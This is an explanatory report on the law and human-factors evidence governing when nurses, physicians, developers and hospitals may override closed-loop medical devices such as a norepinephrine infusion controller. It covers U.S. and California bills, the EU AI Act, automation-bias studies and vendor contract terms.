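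An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock by itself when it detects a dangerous one. In a patient dying of something else, it may keep delivering shocks in the last hours of life. In a 2010 consensus statement, the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart-rhythm specialists, concluded that a patient has the right to have a defibrillator or pacemaker turned off, and that this is neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia. A clinician who objects may decline but should help find a colleague who will do it. Company representatives often know the programming equipment best, but the society advised that they should not deactivate an implant without a clinician's supervision.

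Pacemakers caused more argument, because a patient who depends on one may die within minutes after it is turned off. The society treated the two alike because a patient's right to refuse treatment does not depend on the device.

Patients have often not used this right. *Management of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators in End-of-Life Care* (Goldstein, Lampert and colleagues, 2004) reports interviews with relatives of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator. Clinicians had discussed turning it off in only 27 cases, and eight patients received a shock in the minutes before death. Patients cannot reprogram an implant themselves, so the right is of little use until a clinician raises the subject.

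A patient's right to refuse treatment also has a limit for closed-loop devices. The patient may refuse automatic control of an infusion but has no right to choose the substitute, which here is a nurse adjusting the pump by hand all night. A hospital without the staff for that might offer looser manual control or a transfer. No court appears to have ruled on a patient who accepted the drug and refused only the automation.

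### What the other parties can do

| Party | Ability to stop the device | Permission | Duty | Protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Often none in hospital; insulin pump users have the controls | Strong, for refusing treatment | None | Clinicians must go on offering other suitable care |
| Physician | At the bedside or by giving an order | Licence and hospital privileges | To step in when a competent physician would | Hearing rights under medical staff bylaws; whistleblower law |
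| Nurse | At the bedside | Scope of practice, orders and policy | To respond to danger and escalate | State whistleblower laws, which vary widely |
| Biomedical engineer | Often the deepest, through service menus | Over equipment, not treatment | To take faulty equipment out of use and report it | General whistleblower law |
| Hospital management | Through IT staff and policy | Over whether the hospital uses the device | To provide safe equipment and enough staff | Rarely the issue; the vendor may claim breach of contract |
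| Developer | Remotely, if it built the means | Contract and device law | To correct or recall a dangerous product | Rarely the issue |
| Regulator | Usually none | Over sale and continued use | To the public; patients can rarely enforce it | Broad immunity from lawsuits |

The physician has the widest authority at the bedside but is often away, leaving the nurse with the patient. A nurse's duty can go beyond carrying out orders. Under California's nursing regulations, for example, a registered nurse is expected to act as the patient's advocate by trying to change decisions that are against the patient's interests.

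The nurse's protection depends heavily on the state and on what she did. California bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, which covers a nurse who reports the controller more clearly than one who turns it off. Texas protects nurses who refuse to take part in conduct that would breach their professional duties. That rule is also a poor fit for stopping a closed-loop device, because the device doesn't need the nurse's participation. When a dose is set by hand, it stays the same if she refuses to raise it, but a controller will raise it without her.

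A biomedical engineer can quarantine a pump that fails inspection between patients. During treatment, the engineer should act only when a clinician asks, since changing the pump's behaviour changes the dose. Managers can withdraw a device from every ward, but in states that bar corporations from practising medicine, a manager who directs a particular patient's treatment takes a legal risk.

If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and clinicians to stop using it. The order goes to the company, and a clinician still has to get each patient off the device safely.

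### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a U.S. Senate bill, would permit clinicians to override AI and protect them when they do. Senator Markey introduced it with Senator Blumenthal on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Employers that use AI for clinical decision support would need a policy letting health care professionals override an output "in a timely manner". Professionals could do so when they judge, at the time and within their scope of practice, that the override is appropriate for the patient, or when the law requires it. A later finding that the software was right would therefore not cancel the permission. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override, and set up a committee that has at least as many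 non-managers as managers and meets at least quarterly.

Under the bill, an employer could not punish someone for an override that met those terms. Prohibited punishments include dismissal, worse shifts, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges, so the bill also protects physicians whom the hospital doesn't employ. A nurse could complain to the Department of Labor or sue. A court could award lost pay plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation and order temporary reinstatement while the case continued.

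The bill does not protect against malpractice or negligence claims over an override, so a nurse who wrongly shut down a controller might keep her job but still be sued. It would also bar employers from sharing data on an individual's overrides, except to inform the patient or in legal proceedings. It has no express exception for a hospital's own inquiry before a lawsuit, when the hospital would most want the pump's log.

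Biomedical engineers would usually have no right to override the AI, because they are not licensed to provide health care. The bill's separate protection against retaliation for complaints would still cover them, as it covers anyone working for the employer.

None of this would probably help the nurse with the norepinephrine pump. The U.S. Senate bill defines "AI/CDSS output" broadly, as any recommendation, decision or other output of an AI clinical decision support system (AI/CDSS). A command to run the pump at 12 mL/h is a decision or other output, but it must come from an AI/CDSS, which the bill defines much more narrowly. The technology must support decision-making, using algorithms or models that are based in clinical practice guidelines or derive relationships from training data, and must produce an output that "results in a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or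 analysis".

A PID controller is a poor fit for every part of that. It makes the decision itself instead of supporting somebody else's. Its constants come from an engineer's tuning, not from a guideline or training data. The target of 65 may come from a guideline, but the physician enters it. The controller's output makes the pump run faster. A model predictive controller fits the output part better because it forecasts the pressure before choosing a rate, and a controller trained on patient records would meet the training-data requirement. Even then, a court would have to accept that a device acting alone "supports" decision-making.

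The nurse's lawyer could reply that Congress would not have included "decision" in the definition of an output if it had meant to cover only advice. It would also be strange to protect a nurse who ignores a recommendation to raise the dose but not one who stops a machine from raising it. This argument is reasonable for a learned controller but weak for a PID pump. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words to the definition to cover software that controls a treatment.

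A smaller difficulty is that the bill defines "override" as making a decision contrary to an output. This fits a nurse who changes the controller's rate from 12 mL/h to 8, but it fits less well if she agrees with the rate and turns the controller off because she no longer trusts the gauge.

### California's AB 2575

California came closer to enacting such a law. Assembly Member Liz Ortega's AB 2575 passed both houses in August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. For a few weeks in the spring, the bill would clearly have covered an infusion pump. The 9 April version protected workers who overrode "technology", which included any hardware or software used for a medical or nursing purpose at a health facility, according to *AB 2575* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. Industry groups complained that the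 bill's terms could cover notetaking and scheduling software, and Ortega agreed to limit it to clinical decision support systems.

The final text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 2575*, 2026), defines such a system as AI that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis that "aids clinical decisionmaking". It lacks the Senate bill's broad definition of an output, so a device that simply acts is even harder to include. The AI must also "infer" from its input how to generate outputs, which a fixed PID formula arguably does not do.

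For software that did qualify, the bill had three main provisions.

- **Override.** It declared a state policy that workers giving direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment within their scope of practice. Staff would still have had to follow the employer's written procedures, but a procedure requiring them to defer to the software would not have counted.
- **Non-retaliation.** An employer could not punish a worker "based solely on" overriding the software or relying on it. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, would have investigated complaints and could have ordered temporary relief.
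- **Superseding cause.** A company that developed the system, or a hospital that selected it, could not have argued that a clinician's failure to override it cut off their own liability. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault.

The California Nurses Association co-sponsored the bill with the state's labour federation. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, called nurses the last line of defence for patients and said they catch errors every day that would otherwise reach the bedside. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Ortega argued that employers press staff to defer to the software and that staff then risk being blamed when its advice is wrong. The bill therefore protected staff both when they overrode the software and when they relied on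 it.

The opponents included the California Medical Association, so physicians' and nurses' organisations were on opposite sides. In an 18 August letter to senators, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition objected that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision. It also argued that a hospital would face liability for dealing with a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. Its complaints about paperwork concerned disclosure rules that the final bill no longer contained.

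"Unrestrained" was an exaggeration by the time the bill passed. The word "solely" left a hospital free to discipline a nurse whose override fell below the standard of care, and the final text let the Labor Commissioner consider evidence that the hospital had other reasons for the discipline. After the veto, the California Hospital Association's bill tracker, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, described the bill as barring adverse action "even when a patient is harmed", without mentioning that exception. The coalition had a better point about enforcement. A hospital would often say that it disciplined the nurse for a bad clinical decision, not for disagreeing with software, and somebody would have to decide whether that was true.

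On 28 August, the Senate refused to pass the bill, with 18 votes for and 10 against (LegiScan, *CA AB2575*, 2026). Abstentions left it three votes short of the 21 needed in the 40-seat chamber. Senators agreed to reconsider and passed an amended version three days later.

Newsom's objection was close to the coalition's argument about enforcement. He said in his veto message that the bill would have the Labor Commissioner deciding clinical standards outside that office's expertise, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The drafters had tried to prevent this by not requiring the commissioner to make a final finding on whether the worker met the standard of care. The commissioner would probably still have had to form some view on that question to test the hospital's explanation. However, agencies that handle other whistleblower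 complaints face the same problem, and a bill could have let the commissioner consult the nursing or medical board. Bihorac notes that the message did not discuss the superseding-cause provision, so the veto does not show Newsom's view of it.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which the nurses' union had also sponsored. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed providers' ability to use independent judgment when decision support software informs their care. It does not prohibit retaliation against providers who use that judgment.

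AB 1979 may also affect closed-loop devices, though this attracted little attention. It forbids a facility to use any device that includes AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. Adjusting a vasopressor is plausibly such a function. A hospital could argue that the nurse supervises the controller, that a PID formula isn't AI under the definition, or that federal device law displaces the state rule. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, so a hospital using a learned controller would be wise to record before then who supervises it.

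### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk if it needs certification by an outside body and either is an AI system or contains one as a safety component. Closed-loop treatment devices generally need that certification. As in California, software must "infer" how to generate its outputs to count as AI, and the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Many PID controllers are therefore probably outside the Act, though the Medical Device Regulation still governs them.

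Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For the norepinephrine pump, the preset rate would fit the description of a safe state better than no infusion.

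Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital that names the night nurse as overseer but forbids her to switch the device out of automatic mode without the vendor's approval would seem to breach this requirement. The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the device as instructed presents a risk to health, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

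Article 26 sets no limit on how many patients one overseer can watch, and it leaves the overseer's protection from dismissal to national employment law. A hospital that breaches the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine does not go to the nurse or the patient.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The original date for AI in regulated products was 2 August 2027. The European Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses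 that the Act lists, such as recruitment software, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. A timeline from the Parliament's research service also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

Articles 14 and 26 should apply to closed-loop devices with qualifying AI from August 2028, a year later than planned. A device model already on the market by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, so many hospitals could run older devices for years without an Article 26 overseer. In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of the Act's duties would not apply directly. The outcome of that proposal matters more to hospitals than the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar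 who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

### When the nurse and the physician disagree

Suppose the nurse has a cuff reading of 80 and calls the physician, who sees a pressure of 65 on the remote display and tells her to leave the controller on.

The nurse and the physician agree on the target but disagree about a fact. Lowering the rate would serve the physician's original order, but the nurse has since been told directly not to interfere. The usual rule is that nurses refuse an order they believe will harm the patient and take the objection up the chain of command. Refusing doesn't stop the controller, so the nurse would have to act against the instruction to stop it.

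Neither American bill would have solved this, even if its definitions had covered the pump. Both deal with a clinician who disagrees with software, but once the physician has looked at the display and made a decision, the clinician is disagreeing with the physician. A hospital could argue that overruling the physician is outside the clinician's scope of practice. Under AB 2575, she would still have had to follow a chain-of-command policy, as long as it didn't require deference to the software itself. Article 26 would require a European hospital to give its overseer authority, but it doesn't specify whether the overseer can overrule the physician.

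The hospital can settle in advance who may stop automatic control. Its policy could let either the nurse or the physician move the pump to the preset rate whenever they see an immediate danger. That person would have to stay with the patient until a second physician decides, and automatic control would resume only after that decision. The rule would not allow anyone to stop the drug or change the target. If the physician chose a pressure of 80, perhaps to protect the blood supply to the brain, the nurse could question it but not impose 65.

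Such a rule would cause some unnecessary takeovers. But a takeover at the preset rate is a fairly mild mistake, and a nurse who first checks the height of the gauge will avoid many unnecessary ones.

It is harder to write a rule for the opposite disagreement, in which the physician orders manual control and the nurse objects that she cannot watch the pump because she has another unstable patient. The physician has the authority to decide how to treat the patient, but the order doesn't make another nurse available. The nurse should raise the problem at once, and the hospital then has to find someone to watch the pump or tell the physician that manual control is not safely available.

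### When the developer wants to switch it off

If a developer discovers that an update has made its controllers overdose some patients, and it can disable every installed copy remotely, it does not need the FDA's permission to do so in the United States. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally report this to the agency within ten working days of starting. Once it applies, the EU's AI Act will go further by requiring a developer that believes its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

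These rules give the developer authority over its product, and even a duty to act, but not authority over a patient's treatment. The Heart Rhythm Society's advice about company representatives applies even more strongly to the developer, because a representative with a device programmer is at least in the room with the patient.

If a clinician can still respond in time, the developer should have to get a clinician's confirmation before stopping the AI's control of a device that is already treating a patient. The hospital can make this a condition of remote access. If the hospital refuses to switch the system off despite a credible warning, the developer can notify the regulator, and if a patient is injured, the refusal will count heavily against the hospital.

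In such an emergency, the developer has a good case for switching pumps to the preset rate without consent, but only if a physician has already ordered that rate for the patient, because the order would provide the medical authority the developer lacks. A pump with no such rate on file should sound its alarm and wait for a clinician, unless the hospital and the developer have already agreed on something safer.

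## Whether staff can step in in time

A pump that sounds an alarm and waits for a clinician is safe only if the clinician arrives soon and makes the right change. Most arguments for letting a device control treatment depend on a clinician doing this. In *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation*, Gholami, Haddad and colleagues (2021) compare the arrangement to an autopilot and say the system should alert the clinician to take over if the patient doesn't respond as expected.

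In the norepinephrine case, the nurse gets no alert because the misplaced gauge produces a normal-looking signal. She has to notice the problem herself, work out what the device is doing, decide to overrule it, and be able to adjust the drug by hand, all before the high pressure injures the patient. If she fails at any step, her authority to end automatic control does not help the patient.

Studies of closed-loop devices usually report more about how well the device controlled the patient's readings than about the person supervising it. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, found six automatic ventilation modes on the market and concluded that studies had seldom reported safety and had not examined staff workload enough. Much of the evidence about supervisors therefore comes from studies of people doing other jobs, such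 as directing aircraft or reading mammograms with AI advice.

### Noticing the problem

The FDA uses "complacency" to mean monitoring a technology less regularly or less vigilantly because the user suspects fewer errors and trusts its accuracy more. A good safety record can produce complacency even in staff who aren't lazy. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes an experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task manually. Both experts and novices became complacent. The nurse has probably seen the controller hold the right pressure on every earlier shift, so she has little reason to look closely tonight.

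Telling her to watch harder would not solve this. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), a review of research on pilots and other operators, people cannot keep up efficient attention for hours while waiting for rare, unpredictable failures. In practice, a night nurse doesn't try to. She looks at the pump between other tasks, and the time before she notices a fault depends on how often she looks and how likely each look is to reveal it. If she checks every T minutes, and each check has an independent chance p of revealing the fault, the average delay is

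delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

If staff check hourly and have an even chance of noticing the error each time, the delay averages 90 minutes. Checking every 15 minutes cuts it to about 22 minutes. The real delay would probably be longer, because the checks are not independent. If the screen shows 65 and a staff member accepts it at two o'clock, they will probably accept it at three for the same reason.

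Automation can also reduce how often staff go to the bedside. The review of closed-loop ventilation linked one mode, adaptive support ventilation, to fewer alarms and less time spent at or approaching the ventilator. This helps on a busy ward, but it gives nurses fewer chances to notice something they weren't looking for.

### Understanding what the device is doing

The FDA defines loss of situational awareness as the user's reduced awareness of the patient or the technology because a device has taken over making and carrying out clinical decisions. With the norepinephrine controller running, the nurse may see that the infusion rate is high but not know when it rose, and she may not connect the change with lowering the bed.

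Staff who watch only a patient's blood pressure may be unable to tell better treatment from worse. Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, asked 20 anaesthesia residents and faculty to manage a simulated patient losing two litres of blood over 20 minutes. A week later they repeated the case, but a closed-loop system secretly gave the fluids and the simulator ignored the clinicians' orders. The system started treatment earlier than the clinicians had. The fuller report, *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors* (2011), adds that the patient's heart pumped more blood per minute under automatic control, but mean arterial pressure did not differ. The experiment involved no device failure, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians would have caught one.

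Research outside medicine suggests that the more a system does, the slower people are to pick up what it misses. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants directed simulated air traffic while automation helped them detect aircraft on conflicting paths. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, participants who had worked with less automation resolved it faster. The delay seems likely to be longer in intensive care. A controller's screen shows where an aircraft is, but a patient's blood pressure keeps changing for minutes after the last dose change, so a nurse taking over has to work out what is still to come as well as what is happening now.

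### Deciding to overrule the machine

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the nurse's situation, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour. The physician then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

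The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92 per cent of the unsafe ones. These results are fairly encouraging, but the conditions made unsafe recommendations easier to catch. The physicians had no time pressure, the errors were extreme, and they had committed to a dose of their own before seeing the AI's. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an unsafe dose may have inflated the stopping rate. The experiment also asked each physician directly whether to stop, whereas nobody asks a nurse on a night shift.

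Eye-tracking, which worked for half the physicians, showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe. They did not look more at the monitor or the chart to find out why. This matters little if rejecting the dose is enough. But in the norepinephrine case, a nurse who rejects the dose without finding the misplaced gauge will keep adjusting the drug based on a false reading.

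In half of the unsafe cases, the scripted nurse then tried up to three times to talk the physician out of the decision. The physicians changed their dose only 5 per cent of the time. Holding firm was useful here, because giving way could have led to an unsafe treatment. It would be harmful if the nurse were right and had a cuff reading to prove it, though the experiment didn't test that.

Physicians have done much worse when errors were less obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly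 when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) also reports a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals' diagnoses less accurate than when they had no help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a randomised simulation in breast imaging, more advanced residents had roughly a tenth of the odds of showing the bias compared with less advanced ones, but only 20 residents took part. In the intensive-care simulation, however, senior physicians stopped unsafe doses about as often as junior ones, and the juniors asked for a second opinion far more often.

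These results apply only partly to device control. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026), a review, separates errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The mammogram experiment mostly measured commission. A nurse beside a closed-loop pump is more likely to make an error of omission, and the dose keeps rising while she does nothing, so studies of advice probably understate this danger. However, they may overstate the danger in general because a nurse gets continuing feedback from the patient's condition, which a single mammogram does not provide; for example, a second pressure reading can reveal a wrong dose within a minute.

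### Taking over by hand

The FDA defines skill degradation as losing the ability to make and carry out decisions that automation has consistently handled. The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a 2025 Polish study, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after the endoscopists had been exposed to AI. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall.

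A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients. The trial could have missed a modest loss, because three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, but it still suggests that the Polish result may not apply generally.

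Neither study is strong evidence about nurses supervising infusion pumps. The Norwegian endoscopists still did the colonoscopies themselves throughout, and the AI only pointed things out, whereas a closed-loop controller takes over the whole task of adjusting the drug. If a unit used one for every patient, its experienced nurses would get little practice, and newly qualified nurses might never learn to adjust a vasopressor well. That worry is reasonable, but the colonoscopy evidence cannot confirm it.

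Even a practised nurse needs time to restore the right blood pressure. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which intensive-care nurses followed detailed instructions for norepinephrine, changing the dose every minute or two. They took a median of 32 minutes to reach the blood pressure goal, and a quarter of cases took more than 65 minutes. A nurse who takes over a stable patient at a sensible preset rate should need less time than one starting treatment. But if the controller has been wrong for an hour, she may not know what a sensible rate is.

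How much time she has depends on the fault. The physicians in the sepsis simulation had about seven minutes for each case. That would be soon enough to catch a slow drift in the dose or most insulin problems, but far too late for a stopped pump. In the earlier illustration, the patient's pressure would fall from 70 to about 47 mmHg in that time.

### When stepping in does harm

A supervisor can also be wrong about a controller that is working properly. The largest relevant trial, reported in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned 1,550 patients in three Belgian and Dutch hospitals to insulin dosing by nurses alone or by nurses with software that recommended each dose and the time of the next blood test. Patients in the software group spent a median of 67.0 per cent of the time in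 the target range, against 47.1 per cent in the other group, and did not have more episodes of severe low blood sugar.

Nurses could overrule the software. They followed over 98 per cent of its advice, but 147 times they changed the insulin dose by at least one unit an hour. Dubois and colleagues considered only 14 of those changes justified, including two that prevented low blood sugar. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* (2012) describes a much smaller pilot of another insulin protocol, in which nurses overrode 23 of 194 recommendations, usually to give less insulin. This looks like caution, because low blood sugar is the more immediate danger, but repeatedly giving less insulin leaves a patient's glucose too high.

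The software in the large trial only gave advice, and a nurse had to confirm every dose. It also called for more frequent blood tests, which may explain part of its advantage. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023) reports a randomised trial of a system that controls treatment directly, with 60 patients in each group. The system kept sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation adequate for 87 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent under anaesthesiologists' manual control. Adverse events were common in both groups but somewhat less common with the automatic system.

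Automatic control isn't always better than manual control. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (2025), a randomised trial in burn surgery, the depth of anaesthesia was on target 37 per cent of the time with the automatic system and 43 per cent with standard practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The norepinephrine controller that Sriram and colleagues tested in pigs kept blood pressure on target 57 per cent of the time on average and never settled within 5 mmHg of the target, though the pigs were undergoing surgery at the same time. Manual control can also be poor, with more than two-thirds of hourly pressure readings outside the target range in one trial of vasopressors for shock that Sriram and colleagues cite.

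Unnecessary overrides become a bigger problem as devices improve. Suppose clinicians stop 83 per cent of unsafe doses and 29 per cent of safe ones, as in the sepsis simulation, but only one dose in 100 is unsafe. They would make about 35 unnecessary stops for every justified one. Real clinicians would probably come to trust such a reliable device and stop it less often, but then they would miss more unsafe doses. A hospital can't remove this trade-off by urging staff to be more vigilant.

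It can make a mistaken override less harmful. None of these trials shows that time out of range from an unnecessary override kills patients, and in the insulin trial, 90-day mortality was almost the same in both groups. The margin for error is smaller with a vasopressor, but a few minutes at the preset rate should do the patient little harm, however a jury might later judge the override.

### Designs that could help

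The FDA's recommendations on displays, alarms and training are sensible, but its guidance cites no trials showing that they help staff take over faster or better. The other evidence for the recommendations is mostly indirect.

A screen that shows the dose over the past few hours would let the nurse see that the pump sped up just after she lowered the bed. Explanations of the software's reasoning look less promising. The physicians in the sepsis simulation gave no more attention to the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. However, complacency seems more likely when a system gives no explanation of its behaviour, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Even so, for a pump, the dose history and an independent pressure reading would probably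 be more useful than an explanation of how the algorithm chose the rate.

An alarm can replace the nurse's occasional look with a regular check. If a cuff inflated every 15 minutes and the device reliably sounded an alarm when the cuff and the arterial line disagreed, the average delay in the earlier formula would fall to seven and a half minutes. The alarm should display the disagreement, for example "artery 65, cuff 80, check gauge height", because a general warning tone would leave the nurse to find the cause. The threshold should allow for small differences, since two correct methods of measuring blood pressure often differ by a few mmHg. If the alarm sounds for every such difference, staff will soon start silencing it without looking.

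**Practice with failures.** The FDA suggests that trainees experience complacency, automation failures and missing alarms in practice sessions. The finding that people catch more failures in less reliable systems gives this some support, because a nurse who has recently seen the controller fail in a simulator may watch it more closely on the ward. The effect may not last, so a hospital would need to repeat the sessions. Simulators are also a better place than the ward to maintain manual skills, because switching patients to manual control for practice would give up some of the accuracy that justified buying the device.

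In the sepsis simulation, physicians had to state their own dose before they saw the AI's. Its designers did not present this as a safeguard, but hospitals could also use it as one. A nurse starting a shift could record the infusion rate she expects from the patient's condition before looking at the pump. If the two rates differed widely, she would have a reason to check the gauge. This would take less than a minute, but it has not been tested.

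Developers are in the best position to supply the missing evidence. The FDA warns that some errors in using automation may not be predictable until people use the device in realistic conditions, and it recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults and fallback modes. For the norepinephrine pump, developers could give nurses their normal number of patients, introduce a fault that triggers no alarm, and measure how long it takes to return the simulated patient to the right dose. The test should also include shifts without faults, to count how often nurses take over from a working controller.

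## Contract terms that limit what hospital staff can do

A nurse who notices the fault in time may still hesitate because of a contract she has never read. In the norepinephrine case, the hospital promised the vendor that staff would not change the system without approval. The nurse did not sign the contract, so the vendor would ordinarily have to sue the hospital, rather than her, over a breach. But the promise can still limit what she does through the device's settings, the hospital's policies and her employment.

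A company can build a contract term into its equipment, as Intuitive Surgical does with the da Vinci surgical robot. The company puts a counter in each detachable instrument, typically set to ten uses. The instrument stops working when the counter reaches zero, according to Judge Koh's opinion in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2026), from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. A surgeon who thinks the instrument is still good cannot use it again. A pump vendor could similarly put a password on the menu that ends automatic control, and the nurse would encounter the restriction without knowing that it came from a contract.

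Hospitals also write policies to keep a vendor satisfied. In 2019, about six hospitals hired a repair firm whose partner could reset the use counters on da Vinci surgical instruments. The partner had tested a sample of instruments through 29 uses and found no loss of performance. The vendor, Intuitive, wrote to the hospitals that exceeding the programmed number of uses was a "material breach" and that it might stop accepting service calls for their robots. All of them stopped using the repair service, though no court had ruled that they had to.

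Once a restriction is in hospital policy, a manager can enforce it without mentioning the contract. Most American employees work at will, so their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A nurse disciplined for breaking a rule about automatic mode may never learn that the rule came from the purchasing department. Even the engineers who maintain the equipment may not know. Lee, a Johns Hopkins professor who writes on health law, says hospitals sign most contracts long before those engineers see them.

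### What one published contract contains

In December 2025, Riverside University Health System (2025), a county system in California, agreed to pay Intuitive up to $29.75 million over five years for three da Vinci robots, supplies and maintenance. The contract classifies its terms as Intuitive's confidential information, but the county is subject to California's public records law. The robot follows a surgeon's hands, so it is not a closed-loop device, but the contract is a useful guide to what a vendor may ask for when equipment depends on the vendor's software.

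The contract's use, service and lease terms don't forbid staff from stopping the robot in an emergency. This is only one contract, and private hospitals seldom publish theirs, so a vendor may have asked for such a ban elsewhere. It is also unclear how common the contract's other terms are. An earlier order in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* describes a ban on modifying the system as typical of Intuitive's contracts, but that covers only one company.

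### Modification and off-protocol use

Riverside University Health System's contract with Intuitive forbids the hospital to "modify, disassemble, reverse engineer, alter, or misuse the System". The ban covers adding or removing equipment or software, and reconfiguring what Intuitive supplied without its written permission.

If the norepinephrine contract used the same words, the nurse could probably switch the pump to manual. Using a control that the instructions describe is a way of operating the pump, and the contract requires the hospital to operate it according to the instructions. An engineer who opened the service menu to lower the maximum infusion rate would be reconfiguring the pump. A hospital that connected its own cuff alarm to catch a misplaced gauge would arguably be reconfiguring it too, because it would be adding third-party equipment, even though the alarm would make the device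 safer. The contract doesn't define "misuse", and a cautious manager could take the word to cover almost anything unusual.

Vendors have a fair reason for some of these restrictions. FDA staff told companies informally that resetting the da Vinci counter amounted to remanufacturing the instrument and needed the agency's clearance. One company obtained clearance for its own process in 2022. A hospital that rewrote a drug controller's software would raise the same concern more sharply, but a nurse who pressed a button provided by the developer would not raise it.

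The contract also withdraws the warranty "to the extent" that the hospital has not followed the operating instructions. The warranty covers only repair or replacement, so if staff override the robot in a way the instructions don't allow, the hospital would normally risk only a repair bill, and only if something broke. Breaching the modification ban, however, voids every warranty on the robot and removes the cap on what the hospital might owe Intuitive. Staff who have heard only that some action "voids the warranty" are unlikely to know which of these consequences applies.

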